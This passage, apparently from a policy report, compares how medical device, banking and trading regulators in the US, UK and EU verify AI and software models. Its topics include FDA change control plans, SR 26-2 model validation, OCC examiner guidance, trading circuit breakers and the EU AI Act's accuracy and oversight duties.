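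The two yardsticks are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. It is sensible to use the average to decide whether a service should continue or expand, and control of known hazards to decide whether it needs fixing. They conflict when a fix would take a long time and suspending the service would put more people back behind the wheel. Britain's Act applies versions of both. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver, and for safer roads overall.

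Aviation regulators have traditionally required each hazard to be controlled and given no credit for accidents that a system might prevent. EASA's June 2026 paper would relax this slightly. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never where its failure could be catastrophic. The case for accepting a system because it reduces accidents on average is weaker for airliners than for cars, because fatal airliner accidents are already so rare that a new system could prevent few of them. It may be stronger for small private aircraft, whose pilots crash far more often.

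## What do medical and banking regulators accept in place of a guarantee?

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale, but requires much less evidence of how they perform afterwards. US bank supervisors focus on how a bank manages its models, and let the bank decide how accurate each one must be. Neither sets a maximum error rate comparable to aviation's limits. The strictest controls in finance apply to trading, where software can check each order against a numerical limit.

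### How the FDA clears a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, based on its intended use, technology and test performance. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

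FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list in mid-2025, 96 percent of which had come through 510(k). By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 entries (Laurent, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*), although the FDA cautions that the list is incomplete.

A cleared device comes with a rough contract, in which its intended use, such as reading chest scans of adults, is the precondition and its measured performance replaces a postcondition. That performance is an average over a test sample, so a hospital needs to know whether the sample resembled its own patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 43.5 percent of the summaries gave the patients' sex, and 15.5 percent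 gave their race or ethnicity.

Some clinical software needs no regulatory review. Congress has excluded certain programs that advise health professionals, provided that the professional can independently check the basis for the advice. Other software, including the original Epic sepsis model, has reached patients without clearance.

### Changing a device after clearance

The FDA reviews a device on the assumption that it will stay largely the same afterwards. Significant changes usually require another submission, which protects patients from untested updates but delays improvements. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get future changes approved in advance.

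FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, stresses that the protocol must fix the acceptance criteria in advance.
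3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The FDA reviews the plan with the original device. The manufacturer can then release any update that follows the plan without filing a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The developers also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

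Requiring new evidence for each version is a good answer to the problem of updates. However, the protocol may still allow small losses to add up over a series of updates. Suppose it allows sensitivity in older patients to fall by up to 3 percentage points from the previous version. After five updates that only just pass, sensitivity could be 15 points below the original. Comparing every update with the original as well would prevent this.

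Repeated attempts can also let a poor version pass. If a version must catch at least 85 of 100 test cases, one with a true sensitivity of 80 percent passes about 13 percent of the time. If a manufacturer tried five such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance of at least one passing would be about even. The protocol therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or make the criterion stricter after each failure.

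So far, few manufacturers use these plans. Only 28 of the 168 devices in the 2024 study (16.7 percent) had one, and more than half of those were in radiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues, in a later study, also found that most manufacturers of AI devices do without a plan, and called this a "missed opportunity". A device without a plan is not necessarily less safe, since its manufacturer may never change the model or may submit each change for review. But an unchanged model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

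### What the FDA requires after sale

Device manufacturers must run a quality management system and report adverse events, including deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some devices. But no general rule requires manufacturers to keep checking whether a model's answers are correct. A missed tumour leads to a report only if somebody later connects the diagnosis with the earlier scan. Recall counts such as Lee and colleagues' therefore leave out errors that nobody noticed.

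The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked companies and hospitals which measures they use to track performance in service, where they get the data, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond to a decline. These are the basic elements of continual verification, and the FDA was still collecting ideas about them 30 years after it authorised the first AI device on its list. The request stated that it proposed no change in policy.

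*From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft guidance from earlier in 2025 had already discussed plans for detecting drift after a device is sold. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-List" of lower-priority planned guidance. When Congress passed the FDA's 2026 budget, it gave the agency 90 days to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. In June the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the agency had authorised any such device. The FDA had given RecovryAI's app, which patients use directly, a "breakthrough" designation in March, but this speeds up review and does not permit sale.

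The paper suggests evaluating these devices somewhat as doctors are evaluated. Standard tests of a device's knowledge and safety would come first, followed by a demonstration with real or simulated patients. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the forms this monitoring might take: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

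Reviewing samples would find common errors quickly but provide little evidence about rare ones. If clinicians review 300 answers and find no harmful advice, the 3/n rule supports a claim that fewer than about 1 percent of answers are harmful. A device that gives 100,000 answers a month could still give nearly 1,000 harmful ones.

Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, also points out that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should turn such a device's design requirements into acceptance criteria. Monitoring cannot solve this problem of the missing postcondition, because reviewers need to know what counts as a wrong answer. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the authority for what it describes. Lenz thinks that closer monitoring after sale may require new powers, and notes that the agency has been reluctant in practice to accept weaker evidence before sale in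 exchange for more afterwards. Comments closed on October 19, 2026.

### US guidance on bank models

Banks in the United States follow guidance known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued together in April 2026. Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that it replaced SR 11-7, the standard reference since 2011, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Model validation has three components:

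- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, data and testing. For models that are hard to interpret, they may compare results with another model instead of analysing the theory.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by checking predicted defaults against actual ones.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

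The reviewers should be independent enough to criticise the model and senior enough to get it changed. This process is sensible, and it includes outcomes analysis, which the FDA does not generally require of device manufacturers. But the bank decides what counts as good performance. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 360 do. If defaults were independent, their number would typically vary by about 17 either way, so a gap of 60 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A bank that had decided to act only if defaults reached 375, 25 percent above the forecast, would still do nothing. That threshold might be reasonable, because defaults tend to rise together in a weak economy, but the guidance gives no figure that an examiner could use to challenge it.

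SR 26-2 also falls short of a guarantee because it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but by then the model may already have done damage.

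Banks generally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it before validation. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If a model performs outside the bank's own limits, a correction "may be warranted". SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but under the new guidance the timing depends on the model.

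The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly, though the Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose controls for them through their general risk management. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind it, so it probably would not have covered Knight Capital's order router. Model risk guidance therefore covers only part of the harm that financial software can do.

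### The November 2026 framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of this gap in November 2026 with a framework for national bank examiners. Following a presidential order from that autumn, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what US regulators previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and the term does not imply that the systems are smarter than people. The framework is most relevant to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

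The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rule-based agent that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This principle fits the evidence on agents better than one based on technical complexity would, because the harm depends largely on which actions the agent is allowed to take.

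Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what examiners may consider:

- **Permitted use.** A bank may record what a system is for, which data and tools it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it.
- **Testing.** How thorough, frequent and independent the tests are may depend on how much the use matters.
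- **Monitoring.** A bank may track average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm, in real time where appropriate.
- **Recovery.** For systems with more autonomy or more serious consequences, a bank may document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, continue critical business and repair the damage.

The recovery item is the closest US bank supervisors come to asking for a corrective action for AI agents. A bank that followed it would have to rehearse switching an agent off, which Knight had never planned for with its router. The attention to rare events is also useful, because an agent that performs very well on average can still make one ruinous payment. But the summary uses "may" throughout, and the framework creates no enforceable standard. Banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues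 Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Guidance for examiners can still influence banks, because examiners choose what to ask. Before the framework appeared, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks about AI vendors and "kill switches" in routine examinations, which gives banks some reason to prepare answers. That pressure may have weakened, however. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. Examiners might therefore treat a missing shutdown plan as a documentation problem, even though the bank could later need the plan.

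### Hard limits on trading

Trading rules leave much less to judgement. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must have automatic controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule.

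The limit applies before the trade and covers all orders sent, filled or not. For example, if a broker sets a limit of $50 million and a trading program has already sent orders worth $48 million, the controls must reject another order for $3 million. Like a position limit, this works as a postcondition for any program, including a learned model that nobody can explain. The model can still make bad trades and lose a lot of money within its limit.

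No single broker's limit can prevent many programs from selling at once, so exchanges also halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither pause applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day. The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Separate rules pause trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

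Lending has no equivalent, mainly because a bank may need a year or more to learn that its credit model was wrong. A bank could limit how much it lends based on a new model until it has seen enough loan outcomes to judge the model. This would cap its losses but would not help wrongly rejected applicants.

### Britain's firmer guidance

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also relies on guidance for bank models, but expects more. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA expects each of these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework and to assess itself against the statement's principles at least once a year.

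The British definition of a model is broader than the American one. It includes models with qualitative output, so it can cover language models. Under British rules, banks should also consider applying the same controls to complex rule-based software that affects important decisions. Banks may use unvalidated or underperforming models, but only as a temporary exception, with limits and approval.

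SS1/23 sets no accuracy target either, so it does not supply the missing postcondition. Its advantage is that it makes a specific person accountable when a model's problems go uncorrected. The bank's board also receives a yearly self-assessment of where the bank falls short, which supervisors can ask to see.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has chosen binding law for both sectors. Its AI Act classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as "high-risk", with an exception for fraud detection. It does the same for AI medical devices that need an outside review under European device law, which includes most software used for diagnosis. The main duties relevant to a guarantee concern three subjects:

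- **Accuracy.** The developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, maintain it consistently throughout the system's life and declare it in the instructions. If the system keeps learning in use, the developer must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data.
- **Monitoring.** The developer must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan. The organisation that uses the system must watch how it works, and must suspend it and inform the developer if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.
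- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its outputs and stop it. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to trust automated answers too much.

Users can check performance against the declared accuracy, and a company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act does not define an appropriate level of accuracy. The duty of oversight also depends on people being able to catch errors, and the mammography experiment gives reason to doubt that they can do so reliably once they have seen the model's answer.

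An outside body must assess a high-risk medical device before sale, while the developer of a credit scoring system can assess its own compliance. A bank that uses such a system can meet its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in existing financial law. Planned changes included in the first assessment do not require another one, an arrangement similar to the FDA's change control plans.

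None of these duties applied to credit scoring or medical devices in December 2026. Changes to the law that year postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for medical devices. Medicine has some continual verification in the meantime, because European device law already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use.

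### Medicine and banking compared

The table sets the two US regimes beside the controls on trading.

| Part of a guarantee | AI medical devices | Bank models under SR 26-2 | Trading orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | Intended use and average test performance, which the FDA reviews before sale | Purpose and acceptable performance, which the bank sets | Fixed limits on credit, capital, price and size |
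| Corrective action | Usually a recall or software update after somebody finds a problem | Adjustment or rebuilding if the bank considers it necessary | Automatic rejection of the order or a pause in trading |
| Continual verification | Tests of planned updates and reports of harm, but no general duty to measure accuracy | Outcomes analysis and monitoring, recommended but not enforceable | A check on every order and an annual review of the controls |

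Medical regulation is stronger before a product is used, because an outside agency examines the evidence for that particular product. Banking has the better design for checking a model afterwards, although nothing compels a bank to follow it. This is partly because a bank records its own loans and eventually learns which borrowers default. A device manufacturer often never learns what happened to the patients, because that information is in the hospital's records. A rule requiring manufacturers to measure accuracy would therefore also need to give them a way to get the data from hospitals.

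### Does flexible guidance leave the gap open?

Supporters of flexible guidance argue that no single rule could suit models with such different purposes and risks. Yearly validation may be wasteful for a small bank's simple model but far too rare for a fraud model whose targets change tactics every week. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC has corrected misinterpretations of its earlier guidance and told small banks they need not validate models annually. In medicine, rigid rules can keep a better model from reaching patients. According to RAPS, a Senate committee report found that device developers want the FDA to make full use of change control plans so they can improve products with less disruption.

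Technology also changes faster than rules. A detailed rule from 2023 would have been little help with AI agents that make payments. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators consider definitive guidance on generative AI impractical for this reason, but maintains that banks must still manage the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

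Critics reply that flexibility leaves the hardest decisions to the companies with the most to gain from using the model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves. The OCC's framework has since given them a better idea of what examiners may look for, but it doesn't set a standard to meet. In medicine, the US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Two years later, the FDA was still asking for views on how to monitor the devices.

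How well flexible guidance works probably depends on whom an error harms. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to check its forecasts even without a rule. It loses much less when its model rejects someone who would have repaid, and it may never find out. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which helps applicants spot some mistakes but does not show whether they would have repaid. Similarly, a missed diagnosis harms the patient far more than the manufacturer. The case for an enforceable duty to check the model is strongest for errors like these, which mostly harm people outside the company.

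Regulators could impose such a duty without choosing one accuracy figure for every model. The market access rule requires each broker to set limits and enforce them with software, but lets the broker choose the limits. Regulators could similarly require a manufacturer or bank to declare the performance it expects, measure the model's actual performance in use on a stated schedule, and decide in advance what happens if it falls short. The EU's law already comes close to requiring the first two. However, the measurements would remain weak for models whose outcomes arrive late or never, whatever the law required.
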